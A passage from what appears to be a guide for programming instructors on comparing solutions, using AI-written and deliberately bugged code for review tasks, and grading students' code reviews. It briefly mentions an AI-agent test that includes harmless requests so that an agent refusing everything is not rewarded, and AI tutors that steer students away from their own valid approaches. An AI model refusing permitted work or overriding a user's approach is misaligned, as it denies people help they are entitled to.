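| Flexibility, one at a time | 13.2 | 47.1 | 49.4 |
| Flexibility, side by side | 21.9 | 53.9 | 57.5 |
| Concepts, one at a time | 32.6 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Concepts, side by side | 35.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |

Patitsas and colleagues report that the side-by-side group did significantly better on reading and writing code (p = 0.02) and on flexibility (p = 0.047), but not on concepts. The flexibility result looks fragile because the side-by-side group was already 8.7 points ahead before starting the workbooks, and its later leads were 6.8 and 8.1 points. The first gap was not statistically significant, but the averages give little sign that this group gained more. The evidence is somewhat stronger for reading and writing code, where a lead of 3.4 points grew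 to 6.6 and then fell to 5.6.

None of the students in this experiment were taking an introductory course. Patitsas and colleagues suggest comparing `for` loops with `while` loops in such a course, but they caution that beginners may first need to be fluent in a few methods. The evidence for comparing programs in an introductory course is therefore indirect. It supports comparing two solutions when students know one of them and have enough time, but it does not support giving beginners a whole collection of solutions.

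### Does AI supply real variety?

In 2022, Finnie-Ansley and colleagues reported that Codex wrote varied programs for the Rainfall problem, but some of that variety came from mistakes. Better models make fewer mistakes, so their programs could also be more alike.

A more recent experiment, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), measured the variety of programs that people write with AI. Twenty programmers, nearly all graduate students, each attempted two tasks with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4.1 and two without AI. In each condition, one task required an efficient algorithm and the other required designing a small application. Of the 40 solutions in each condition, 32 were fully correct with AI and 18 without it.

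The researchers measured variety in two ways. For the first, a model turned each solution into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, which represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine distance between the lists *a* and *b* for each pair of solutions to the same task:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so similar solutions have a distance close to zero. On the algorithm tasks, the average distance was 44.9% lower with AI (p = 0.005). On the design tasks it was 15% higher, but that difference was not significant.

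For the second measure, two researchers identified the main idea of each solution and counted the unique ideas. The article's text gives 18 unique ideas in each condition, but its table adds up to 20 without AI and 19 with it. On the algorithm tasks alone, the count was 9 without AI and 6 with it, not a significant difference.

The two measures can give different results because only one depends on how many people use each idea. Suppose ten students write `has_duplicate` without AI. Four use nested loops, three sort the list and three use a set. Ten others work with AI, and eight use a set, one uses nested loops and one sorts the list. Both groups have three ideas, but two programs picked at random from the first group use different ideas 73% of the time (33 of 45 pairs), compared with only 38% in the second (17 of 45).

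The 44.9% figure is based on few programs. Only two of the four algorithm tasks had enough solutions in both conditions to compare, and the percentages in the article imply that at most 12 solutions written without AI and 8 written with it came from those two tasks. An embedding also captures more than the choice of algorithm. It might place the list and set versions of `seen` very close together, although the list version does far more computation.

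Nor did the experiment test what a model produces when someone asks it for different methods. It does suggest that repeating the same request is a poor way to collect them. If a chatbot used a set 80% of the time and each of the other methods 10% of the time, the chance that three independent requests would return all three methods is

3! × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.048

or about 5%. An instructor who already knows the three methods can simply ask for each one.

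### Tutors that change the student's approach

Getting help can also reduce the variety of students' solutions. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) tested how AI tutors respond to students who choose different valid methods. It used 150 interview-style programming problems, each with a simple but slow solution, a better one and the most efficient one. The students were simulated, and the tutors were four open-weight models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

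In one conversation, the problem was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The simulated student suggested comparing each number with the later ones, much like the nested loops above. The tutor called this a good start, then pointed out that it was slow and asked about storing the numbers already seen. That hint is reasonable for someone with a working program, but this student had not written one yet.

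Tutors supported the student's approach in only 28% to 59% of conversations, depending on the model and the set-up. Even these figures are generous, because general advice that would suit any approach also counted as support. Three of the four models gave support more often when they began by asking what the student had tried, at least if the student's reasoning was sound. Once students had finished a solution, the tutors sometimes missed the chance to introduce a better one, and around 6% to 7% of the time they steered the student towards a less efficient one.

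Cen and Sonkar did not test real students, so they can't say whether the steering affects learning. GPT-OSS also classified the responses, including its own. Still, a student who follows such hints may end up with the tutor's program and have no second method to compare it with. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling students to finish their own version before asking for another.

### Several explanations of one program

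Keeping one program and varying its explanation takes even less work. Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, tried this in late 2024 with 971 first-year engineering students. Each student saw two short recursive programs in C, each with three explanations by GPT-4o. For the generic version, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same request three times. In the diverse version, one explanation focused on what the code does, another on the concept behind it and the third on the program's goal.

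Students then answered a multiple-choice question and an open question about each program. Nearly everyone got the multiple-choice questions right in both conditions. On the open questions, students with diverse explanations did about 8 percentage points better for all three programs. For a program that adds up an array, for example, 47.9% answered correctly with diverse explanations and 40.2% with generic ones.

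The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.095). Without the correction, the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, so the trial does not rule out a small benefit. Students' ratings of how helpful the explanations were did not differ significantly either.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that their explanations may not have varied in the way students needed. This seems plausible because students had to compare recursion with a loop in the open question about the array program, but the code and explanations on their screens showed only recursion. According to variation theory, a version with a loop would have been more useful than a third description of the recursive one. The trial therefore provides little evidence about showing students different solutions.

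### Requesting, sorting and limiting the set

The instructor should first decide what students should notice. For `has_duplicate`, that might be how remembering earlier numbers saves work. The natural pair to compare is then the nested-loop solution and the set solution, and students who have finished a chapter on loops will already understand the nested loops.

If the instructor doesn't know what methods exist, a first request can ask for a list of approaches, with one sentence on each and no code. The second request then names the methods and keeps everything else the same:

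> Write the Python function has_duplicate(items) in two versions. The first must compare every pair with nested loops. The second must use a set to store the numbers already checked. Use the same variable names wherever the two versions do the same thing, and use no imports, list comprehensions or comments.

Asking for both versions together makes it easier to keep the names and layout the same. Asking for short programs also helps, since the AI-assisted solutions that Saghi and colleagues collected averaged 75 lines, versus 46 for those written without AI. Each program then goes through the checks for AI-written solutions, because comparing two programs is confusing if one is accidentally wrong.

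To sort a larger collection, the instructor can describe how each program solves the problem in one sentence, without mentioning names or syntax. "It stores the numbers read so far and checks each new one against them" describes the set version whether it uses a `for` or a `while` loop. The instructor then groups programs that have the same description and keeps the clearest one in each group. The list and set versions of `seen` would share a group, so it helps to count the steps each program takes on a long list before discarding any.

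Students' own submissions are another source. The programmers in Saghi and colleagues' study produced more varied algorithms without AI, and a class will probably include some approaches the instructor did not think of. A classmate's program is also likely to use only what the course has taught. The instructor should ask for permission and remove names before sharing a submission.

Two programs are enough for a first comparison. In the successful mathematics experiments, students saw two solutions at a time, and even that was too much for some beginners. Teachers can leave the version that sorts the list for the next lesson, when students can compare it with a method they already know.

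In *How can cognitive science research help improve education?*, Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2020) recommend placing the examples side by side, using the same terms for matching parts and asking about specific differences instead of just telling students to compare. For the nested loops and the set, the questions might be:

1. Trace both programs on [4, 7, 9, 7]. How does each one discover the second 7?
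2. How many comparisons or lookups does each program make on this list, and on a list of 1,000 different numbers?
3. When would you be happy to use the slower program?

On the short list, the nested loops make five comparisons and the set version makes four lookups, so students have to think about longer lists to see why the choice matters. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues advise teachers to explain the main point after students have made their own comparison, since students may learn more from the explanation then.

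They also report an experiment on decimals in which pupils who compared correct solutions with incorrect ones learned more than those who compared only correct ones. Once a class can compare two correct versions of `has_duplicate`, the instructor could add a third that starts its inner loop at `i` instead of `i + 1`. This version compares each number with itself, so it returns `True` for every non-empty list. The instructor should tell students that one of the versions is wrong, so nobody takes it as a model.

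## Setting a task in which students review code

In a review task, students test, criticise, compare or repair code they did not write. For a small one, a teacher might ask a class which of three `has_duplicate` programs is wrong. Longer review tasks need more planning, because students can often complete them without understanding the code.

Suppose an exercise asks for the longest dry spell in a list of daily rainfall readings, meaning the largest number of zeros in a row. This program looks reasonable:

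```python
def longest_dry_spell(readings):
    longest = 0
    current = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r == 0:
            current += 1
        else:
            if current > longest:
                longest = current
            current = 0
    return longest
```

The program correctly returns 2 for [0, 0, 5, 0], but it returns 1 instead of 2 for [0, 5, 0, 0]. It updates `longest` only when a wet day ends a dry spell, so it misses a spell that lasts until the end of the list.

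### What students hand in

A student told to "find and fix the bug" can simply change lines until the tests pass. If the only failing test is [0, 5, 0, 0], changing the last line to `return current` makes it pass, but the program then wrongly returns 1 for [0, 0, 5, 0]. Instructors can also ask students to do more than fix the bug.

| What students hand in | Example for the dry-spell program | How students can get by without understanding |
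|---|---|---|
| A failing input | [0, 5, 0, 0], wrong output 1, correct output 2 | Try many lists and compare the results with a working program |
| A diagnosis | "It never compares the last spell with `longest`" | Describe the wrong output instead of its cause |
| A repair | `return max(longest, current)` | Change lines until the tests pass |
| A comparison | Why a version that updates `longest` on every dry day needs no check at the end | List differences in names and layout |

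Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2024), in *BugSpotter*, tested the first option with 741 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Each student saw a specification and a faulty program, and had to give an input, the program's output on that input and the correct output. The software accepted an answer only if both outputs were right and a repaired version of the program gave a different output on that input. Students have to read the specification to work out the correct output and trace the code to work out the faulty one.

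Many students found it hard to choose an input that exposed the bug, even though they were near the end of the course and knew that every program was wrong. On programs with AI-written bugs, 67.2% succeeded when the program was meant to add up the positive numbers in a list, but only 39.2% succeeded on a version of Rainfall. One faulty Rainfall program didn't check for a zero count. An answer of 1, 2 and 3 followed by the end marker would fail, because the faulty and correct programs would both output 2.00.

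The repair may be the least informative thing to collect. According to earlier research that Pădurean and colleagues cite, novices can usually fix a bug once they know where it is, and the difficulty lies in finding it. A sensible order is to ask for the failing input first, then a one-sentence diagnosis, and only then the repair. (How to mark a diagnosis fairly is a separate problem.)

### What students learn from faulty examples

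Education researchers call a worked solution with at least one wrong step an erroneous example. *The influence of the order and congruency* describes one theory of why such examples might help, which is that students get stuck at a wrong step, and getting unstuck takes a kind of reflection that a correct solution doesn't require.

Studying erroneous examples has a small average benefit. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving, and found an overall effect of g = 0.136. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied erroneous examples would score higher than about 55% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

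In programming, how much students learn from flawed examples seems to depend greatly on the kind of error. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, randomly assigned 128 novices to examples with syntax errors, errors of logic or meaning, both or neither. Students were fairly good at finding and correcting the syntax errors, and they learned more as a result. They rarely found the errors of logic, and including those errors made no difference to their learning.

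This is a problem for anyone who wants beginners to review AI-written code. Current models seldom make syntax errors, and a compiler catches them anyway. The errors worth teaching students to catch are mostly logic errors, which novices in that experiment could not find without more help.

A small trial suggests that students can get better at reviewing code. In *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?*, Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews (2016) studied volunteers in a database course who were learning SQL, a language for querying databases. One group alternated between correct examples and problems. In the other group, half of the examples contained errors that students had to correct. Among students who started with low scores, marks on debugging questions rose from 38.9% to 87.5% in the group with faulty examples, and from 41.7% to 56.9% in the other.

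Each group had only six such students, and 38 of the 64 volunteers had dropped out before the final test. The debugging questions also had the same form as the faulty examples, so one group had practised for them. Overall test scores did not differ significantly.

*Example-Based Learning in Software Engineering Education* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Griffin in which some students learning Python received problem sets with intentional bugs and others received the same kind of material without them. The bugs did not hinder learning, which may reassure instructors who worry that showing beginners wrong code will teach them to write it. Students may still dislike working with erroneous examples at first, since *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, 2019) associates such examples with confusion and frustration as well as with better results.

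### Asking for an explanation

Alemdag and colleagues also found that students learned more from erroneous examples when the material explained the error, or asked them to explain it, than when it did neither. So a task that only asks students to find the bug is probably a poor use of a faulty program.

*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) makes a similar case for reviewing AI-written solutions, and suggests having students identify the first invalid step, justify why it fails and propose a correction. For the dry-spell program, the questions might be:

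1. Trace the program on [0, 5, 0, 0]. What are `longest` and `current` after the last reading?
2. What should the program have done by then that it has not done?
3. Why does it still give the right answer for [0, 0, 5, 0]?
4. Change the program so that it works for both lists.

After the last reading, `longest` is 1 and `current` is 2, so the first answer points to the fault. The third question is the hardest to answer by guessing, because the student has to see that the missed spell at the end of [0, 0, 5, 0] is shorter than the one the program has already recorded.

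It may also help to have students think about the exercise before they see the program. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, students looked for errors while thinking aloud. Most average students went straight from the question to the given solution and were easily influenced by it, while most of the stronger ones tried to write their own solution first. That doesn't prove that the habit made them stronger, but teachers can easily encourage it by withholding the program until students have written down the correct output for two or three inputs.

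### When the AI leaves nothing to criticise

Codex's Rainfall programs failed so many tests that an instructor could have collected faulty code just by asking for solutions. Today's models solve most introductory exercises correctly, and a class that reviews 20 correct programs in a row will soon stop looking for faults. An instructor can instead ask a model for bad code, add faults to good code, or choose programs large enough to have real weaknesses.

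The easiest way to get flawed code for students to review is to ask a model for it. Denny and colleagues proposed generating solutions of varying quality for students to critique, and a request can name the weakness, such as repeated code or a variable used for two purposes. A vague request for "a bad solution" may produce code that nobody would write, so it is better to specify a mistake that a beginner would make. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Denny and colleagues (2024) found that models could produce a realistic mix of student errors if the request described common errors and how often they occur.

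Models can also write questions that target a particular misconception. For *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), researchers had Claude Fable 5 write two code-tracing questions for each of 30 known misconceptions about Python. They checked all 60 questions by hand and revised four to fit the misconception better.

Injecting a bug into a correct program gives the instructor more control, because the correct version is available to check against. The BugSpotter tool prompts a model for ten faulty versions of a function, each with a repaired version and an explanation. It discards any pair that doesn't compile or takes too long to run. The repaired version must then pass every test, and the faulty version must fail at least one. With GPT-4o, an average of 5.3 out of 10 pairs passed these checks.

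The remaining programs can still be unsuitable. The researchers requested one bug per program, but GPT-3.5's versions of Rainfall contained 2.4 different bugs on average. A student who finds one of two bugs but can't make the tests pass may think the correct diagnosis was wrong. The researchers therefore selected the five exercises per problem that students saw. Students did slightly better on five others with bugs written by an instructor, but the difference was not significant for any of the three problems (the lowest p-value was 0.065).

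Larger programs give students more to criticise because code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews research on the quality of AI-written code. In one experiment, automatic checkers found style or maintainability problems in nearly half of ChatGPT's solutions to Java and Python tasks. In another, AI-written Java had more "code smells" (signs of poor design, such as very long functions) than professional code, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Several models in that comparison are old, but one company's analysis found that a newer model passed more tests while its bugs became more severe, so better test scores don't guarantee better code in other respects.

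*Teaching Code Refactoring using LLMs* (Khairnar, Rajoju and Gehringer, 2025) describes a software engineering course at North Carolina State University where students used AI to find and fix code smells in a long-lived open-source project. It reports student feedback but not yet an analysis of the code. Such a project would overwhelm students in a first programming course. Their instructor could instead give them a program of about 100 lines that combines several earlier exercises, and ask which parts would be hardest to change.

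### The Auckland experiment with injected bugs

The largest classroom test of injected bugs took place in a later run of the Auckland course, in the second half of 2025. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, presented at the computing education conference ICER in August 2026, analyses 2,636 sessions by 917 students. A session is one student's work on one task. The lab was graded homework with a one-week deadline, and students got credit for solving at least two of five tasks in C:

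- count the negative numbers in an array (C's basic kind of list)
- find the position of the last zero
- sort part of an array
- fill every row and column of a grid that contains a 1 with 1s
- add two binary numbers

Students did not start with a program. They described the task in words, and the platform handled each request as follows.

1. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, writes a program from the student's description.
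2. The platform runs the program on hidden tests.
3. If the program fails, the student sees it unchanged. The researchers call its fault a natural bug, and it often comes from a vague or incomplete description.
4. If the program passes, the platform asks the same model for five versions of it with a realistic bug.
5. The platform compiles and tests these versions, and shows the student the first one that runs and fails.

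If none of the five qualified, which happened in about 7% of cases, the student saw the correct program. Otherwise, the student could edit the code or send another request, but a better request only led to another injected bug. Students therefore had to repair some code by hand to finish a task, unless they were shown a correct program.

The injected bugs were mostly tiny. In the counting task, for example, `count++` might become `count += 2`, so the program counted every negative number twice. In the search for the last zero, the program might return `i + 1` instead of `i`. The table shows what students did when the first reply in a session was faulty.

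| | Natural bug | Injected bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Sent a new request first | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Immediate success overall | 51.2% | 89.9% |
| Immediate success after editing | 63.3% | 92.2% |
| Immediate success after a new request | 43.3% | 87.7% |
| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

The size of an edit is the number of characters a student would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the faulty program into their final version. For example, changing `count += 2` back to `count++` is an edit of size four.

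The overall success rates need some care. When a student sent a new request, the researchers counted it as a success if the new program would have passed before the platform put a bug in it. After an injected bug, the student's previous request had already produced a correct program, so merely repeating it would probably have counted. It is safer to look at repairs by hand. Multiplying the share of students who edited by their success rate gives

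0.676 × 0.922 ≈ 0.62

for injected bugs and 0.454 × 0.633 ≈ 0.29 for natural ones. So students repaired the code themselves straight away in about 62% of first encounters with an injected bug, and in about 29% with a natural bug.

This doesn't mean that injected bugs are easier or that they make students better at debugging. Students met an injected bug only after describing the task well enough to get a correct program, so they probably understood it better on average, and the researchers reject a causal comparison for this reason. The mix of tasks also differed. In the binary addition task, which had the lowest success rate, 93% of first replies had natural bugs and 4% had injected ones. When each task is considered separately, the preference for editing was clear for counting and for finding the last zero, but not for sorting or the grid.

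The experiment also didn't measure whether students notice bugs on their own. The instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. The hidden tests then showed them that the program had failed. A student who fixed `count += 2` under those conditions might still have accepted it from a chatbot at home.

The researchers also did not measure later learning. They had no group without injected bugs and gave no test afterwards, and they call for experiments with tests before and after. Their evidence is students' opinions. About 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than the AI's. In written comments, many named debugging and understanding code as benefits. One valued seeing "more generic bugs rather than just the ones you are always making yourself".

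The strongest conclusion is that the task is practical to run. Hundreds of beginners read and repaired code that a model had originally written correctly, and 97.8% of those who took part earned the credit, with almost no work by the instructor during the lab. In a course where students otherwise paste in correct answers, this gives them useful practice, whatever its effect on exam results.

### Revealing the failure and including correct programs

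An instructor can give students the failing input, tell them only that the program is wrong, or leave them to judge whether it is. Research on novices supports starting with plenty of help. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on probability in which beginners learned significantly more when the material highlighted the errors, but advanced students did not benefit.

In week 4, students might therefore get the dry-spell program with the input [0, 5, 0, 0] and explain what goes wrong. A few weeks later, they might have to find a failing input for a similar program. By the end of the course, they could receive four programs without being told how many are faulty.

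That last version matters because a task in which every program is wrong teaches students that they can call code faulty without checking it. At Auckland, about nine in ten of the AI's replies were faulty, so a student who called them all faulty would nearly always have been right. If two of four programs are correct, the same student judges only half of them correctly.

Experienced programmers need this practice too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, participants were about as confident when judging incorrect assertions as when judging correct ones, though far less accurate. To discourage guessing, the task can require evidence for either verdict. A student who calls the dry-spell program faulty gives an input that makes it fail, and one who calls another program correct lists the inputs they tried and explains why they chose them. For a correct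 version of the dry-spell program, those inputs should include an empty list, a list of only zeros and a list that ends with a dry spell.

Students should also know that some of the bugs are deliberate. The platform at Auckland didn't label bugs as natural or injected while students worked, and one student later speculated that AI models give wrong answers on purpose to make people send more requests. The researchers want to test how openness about injected bugs affects trust. Until then, telling students that "some of these programs contain bugs we put there" seems safer, and it doesn't give away the answers as long as students don't know which ones.

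### One shared program or several

If everyone reviews the same program, the instructor has only one to check and the class can discuss it afterwards, but one student can post the answer for all the others. Giving each student a freshly generated bug avoids this, but then nobody has checked the program before the student sees it. The Auckland platform produced between 43 and 112 different injected bugs per task, far too many for a class discussion.

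A small pool is a reasonable compromise. The instructor could prepare five faulty versions of `longest_dry_spell`, check them all and assign them at random. One version might not reset `current` after a wet day, and another might start `longest` at 1, which gives the wrong result only when there are no dry days. Students with different versions can explain their bugs to each other.

The versions won't be equally hard. For all three problems in the BugSpotter experiment, students did best on the exercises an expert had ranked as easy and worst on the hardest one. These differences hardly matter for practice, but to make a graded task fair, the instructor would need to pick versions of similar difficulty. Students can still give the program to a chatbot, even with a pool of versions or a personal bug, so unsupervised reviews are better for practising skills than for proving them.

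### Reviewing classmates' programs

Classmates' code is another source of programs with real weaknesses, and courses used it for review long before AI could write code. *Does peer code review change my mind on my submission* traces peer review in programming courses back at least two decades. According to *Qualitative analysis of peer reviews of a large introductory programming course*, earlier research found that reviewing leads students to spend more time on a subject and reflect on their own work. Several peer reviews together can also be about as good as one expert review.

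The case for having students review AI-written code relies on research on peer review, in which students have usually just written a program for the same task and their comments may help a classmate. A student reviewing a chatbot's program may not have attempted the task, and the comments may not help anyone. Low engagement is common even when students review classmates' code, and it could be worse when no author will read the comments.

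There is also little evidence about which design works best. Turner noted in *Exploring Peer Review in the Computer Science Classroom* (2009) that few researchers had compared forms of review. Turner varied what students reviewed, the type of review, the level of the class and when in the project the review took place. The type of review seemed to affect engagement and understanding, but Turner thought this needed further investigation.

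Having students write the bugs is one way to keep the benefits of peer review. *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023) found that people who deliberately made errors and corrected them applied their knowledge better in distant contexts than people who spotted and corrected others' errors. The study wasn't about programming courses, but the idea is easy to try in one. Each student takes their own working `longest_dry_spell`, adds a bug that the ordinary tests miss and passes the program to a classmate. This requires the student to know which inputs the tests leave out. The student also gives the instructor an input that triggers the bug, so a short script can confirm that the bug is real before anyone spends time looking for it.

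## Grading students' judgements of code

A script can confirm that a student's input triggers a bug, but not that the student is right to call a program badly organised. Students' code reviews often contain both kinds of claim, and a grader has to treat them differently.

When a question asks whether a program is faulty and on which input, anyone can check the answer by running the program. The question of whether code is good has no clear answer until the instructor has said what the program is for and which qualities count. If a task mixes the two questions, a student can earn marks for sensible remarks about variable names without noticing that the program gives wrong answers.

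### Scoring verdicts on ten programs

Suppose students judge ten programs, five of which are faulty. Student A calls all ten faulty. Student B flags four of the faulty programs and one sound one. If students earn one mark for each faulty program they flag, A scores 5 and B scores 4, although A may not have read any of the code.

A fairer score is the average of the hit rate (the share of faulty programs that the student flags) and the correct-acceptance rate (the share of sound programs that the student accepts).

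| | Faults found | Hit rate | Correct-acceptance rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 5 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Student B | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A student who accepts all ten programs also gets 50%, and students who toss a coin get 50% on average. So it makes sense to give no marks for 50% and scale up from there, so that A gets nothing and B gets 60%.

Averaging the rates treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. An instructor who considers missed faults worse could give the hit rate two-thirds of the weight. Before any rescaling, A would then get 67% and B would still get 80%.

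A student who rejects every program would get a perfect score on an accept-or-reject test with no correct programs. In the course described in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, students evaluated ChatGPT's answers to problems that the instructors had chosen because its answers were consistently wrong or incomplete. Students had to explain the errors, so simply rejecting every answer would not have earned full marks, but the task could not show which students would also reject a correct solution. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *sudo L7* when they designed a test for AI coding agents. They included harmless requests alongside hazardous ones because a test with only hazards would reward an agent that treated every request as hazardous.

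One sound program among ten is too few, because wrongly marking it as faulty would lower a student's score by 50 points. Even with five sound and five faulty programs, a student who guesses has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight verdicts right, so about 11 students would do so in a class of 200 guessers. Requiring an input that makes each faulty program fail reduces the effect of luck, since a student would have to find five such inputs.

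### Criteria for quality

For questions about quality, the instructor has to choose the criteria and explain them to students. The table below lists four common criteria, and its last column gives one thing a grader can look for under each in a beginner's program.

| Criterion | Meaning | Something to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | How easily someone in the class can follow the code | Names describe the values they hold |
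| Structure | How well the program divides up the work | No block of code appears twice |
| Simplicity | Whether the program contains only what the exercise needs | Deleting any part would break it |
| Efficiency | How much time and memory the program needs as the input grows | It doesn't repeat a search it could do once |

These criteria can conflict. Here is another way to find out whether a list contains a duplicate:

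```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    return len(set(items)) < len(items)
```

The set is shorter than the list if any value repeats. This version is simpler than the loop that adds numbers to a set one at a time. But the loop stops at the first duplicate, while this version always processes the whole list. If the first two of a million numbers are equal, the loop finishes after two lookups.

"Which is better?" is a poor exam question because a student could reasonably prefer either program. The instructor could instead ask, "This function will check lists of a million readings, most of which contain a duplicate near the start. Which version would you use, and what do you give up?" In a good answer, the student chooses the loop and notes that it is longer. For ten numbers typed in by a user, the short version would be better.

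Conflicts like this also occur in larger programs. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o rewrote Python classes and removed code smells but made the code less readable. A grader who counted only code smells would have judged the rewrite an improvement.

Some criteria are also specific to a course. Dickey, Vento and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeStylist* that courses have their own conventions for names, comments and layout, and that students often learn them only from delayed and inconsistent feedback. It is unfair to mark students down for accepting code that breaks a convention they hadn't been told about.

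Beginners don't need to apply all four criteria at once. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes an online workshop of about 70 computing educators, where participants suggested having students criticise correctness and style first, and efficiency and design later.

### A rubric for written reviews

A written review is harder to mark than a verdict because it can be partly right. Suppose students review this function, which should return the readings that are not negative, in their original order:

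```python
def remove_negatives(readings):
    for r in readings:
        if r < 0:
            readings.remove(r)
    return readings
```

It works on [3, -1, 5]. But on [3, -1, -2, 5] it returns [3, -2, 5], because removing −1 moves −2 into its place and the loop has already passed that position.

A short rubric could give up to two marks for each of five things, and none where the review meets neither description.

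| | 2 marks | 1 mark |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Names the line responsible | Points to a larger part, such as "the loop" |
| Evidence | Gives a failing input with the actual and correct outputs | Gives a failing input but not both outputs |
| Consequence | Explains how the fault would affect someone using the program | Only mentions that the output is wrong |
| Priority | Puts the most serious problem first | Identifies it but gives a minor one equal weight |
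| Repair | Proposes a change that fixes the fault | Proposes a change that is vague or fixes only some cases |

Here is a weak review:

> The loop is confusing and r is a bad name. I don't think it works for every list. I would use a list comprehension instead.

And a strong one:

> The function returns [3, -2, 5] instead of [3, 5] when given [3, -1, -2, 5]. The line readings.remove(r) shortens the list while the loop is going through it, so the loop skips the next reading. An average taken afterwards would be too low, with no error message. I would fix this before changing the name r. The function could add each reading that is zero or more to a new list and return that.

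| | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 (only "the loop") | 2 |
| Evidence | 0 | 2 |
| Consequence | 0 | 2 |
| Priority | 0 (starts with a name and never identifies the fault) | 2 |
| Repair | 1 (could work, but doesn't explain what to keep) | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 10 |

Nothing in the weak review is plainly false, and a grader going by general impression might give it half marks. But the review would fit almost any program with a loop, which suggests that the student did not find the fault.

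The scale has only three levels because graders may not be able to tell four apart reliably. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* when they first tried four levels for each criterion in a similar rubric, which they developed for feedback on students' explanations of code.

Students need an incentive to think about which problems matter most, because style is the easiest thing to comment on. *Code Review in the Classroom* (2020) reports a classroom activity with 129 students in which programming style attracted more comments than any other category, 72 out of roughly 300. To mark students' priorities consistently, the instructor should decide beforehand how serious each known problem is. Heiner and colleagues' task writers rate seriousness on four levels, from "minor" to problems that are the point of the whole task. The grader doesn't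 see the levels while marking, so they can't influence its decision on whether an answer meets a criterion.

Older schemes put more weight on how a review is written. In *A Motivation Model of Peer Assessment in Programming Language Learning* (2014), students gave each reviewer of their code up to 25 points each for being complete, constructive, objective and concise. A review could have most of these useful qualities and still be wrong about the program.

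The rubric needs a small change for correct programs, where students list the inputs they tried instead of one that fails. They can also suggest an improvement to the code's quality, but get no marks for inventing a fault.

A clear rubric also gives a chatbot precise instructions for writing the answer. One instructor at the workshop asked for transcripts of students' evaluations, and students had AI produce those too. Another participant suggested hiding some criteria, but that seems unsuitable for questions of quality, which students can't answer fairly without knowing the criteria.

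### How to measure agreement between graders

If two graders often give the same review different marks, a student's grade depends on which grader reads it. The percentage of cases in which they agree can be misleading because graders who pass nearly everyone will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two assistants each mark the same 100 reviews as pass or fail. They both pass 72, both fail 12 and disagree on 16, so they agree 84% of the time. Each of them passes 80 reviews. If they had handed out those passes at random, both would pass a review 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), for 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

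κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scales with more than two levels, a weighted version counts scores of 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 2. Researchers often call values between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and values between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) sensibly uses these labels only as rough descriptions.

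### Agreement among human graders

The most direct evidence on introductory programming is discouraging. For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), Messer, Brown and colleagues asked 28 King's College London students, ranging from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, to grade real first-year Java projects. Each group of four graded the same 40 projects with the course's own rubric. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

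| | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 |
| Code elegance (design and lack of duplication) | 0.10 |
| Documentation | 0.06 |
| Readability | 0.05 |

Four graders gave one project a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The project completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Two graders marked it down heavily for this, and the other two mostly overlooked it.

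Graders were also inconsistent when they marked the same work twice. Messer and colleagues included one project from each grader's first batch in the second, and 22 of the 28 graders did not notice. Only one of those 22 gave it the same four grades again. For correctness, the average change was 1.79 steps on the letter scale, nearly the difference between an A and a B+. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

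These figures probably overstate the problem for a short review task. Most of the graders had never graded before, the projects were open-ended, and the scale ran from A++ to F. Most projects also got high grades, which can lower alpha even when graders are fairly close. Average agreement on another measure, which is less sensitive to this, was about 0.6, still below the same threshold. Graders disagreed most about the middle grades, where the rubric used vague terms such as "some" and "majority".

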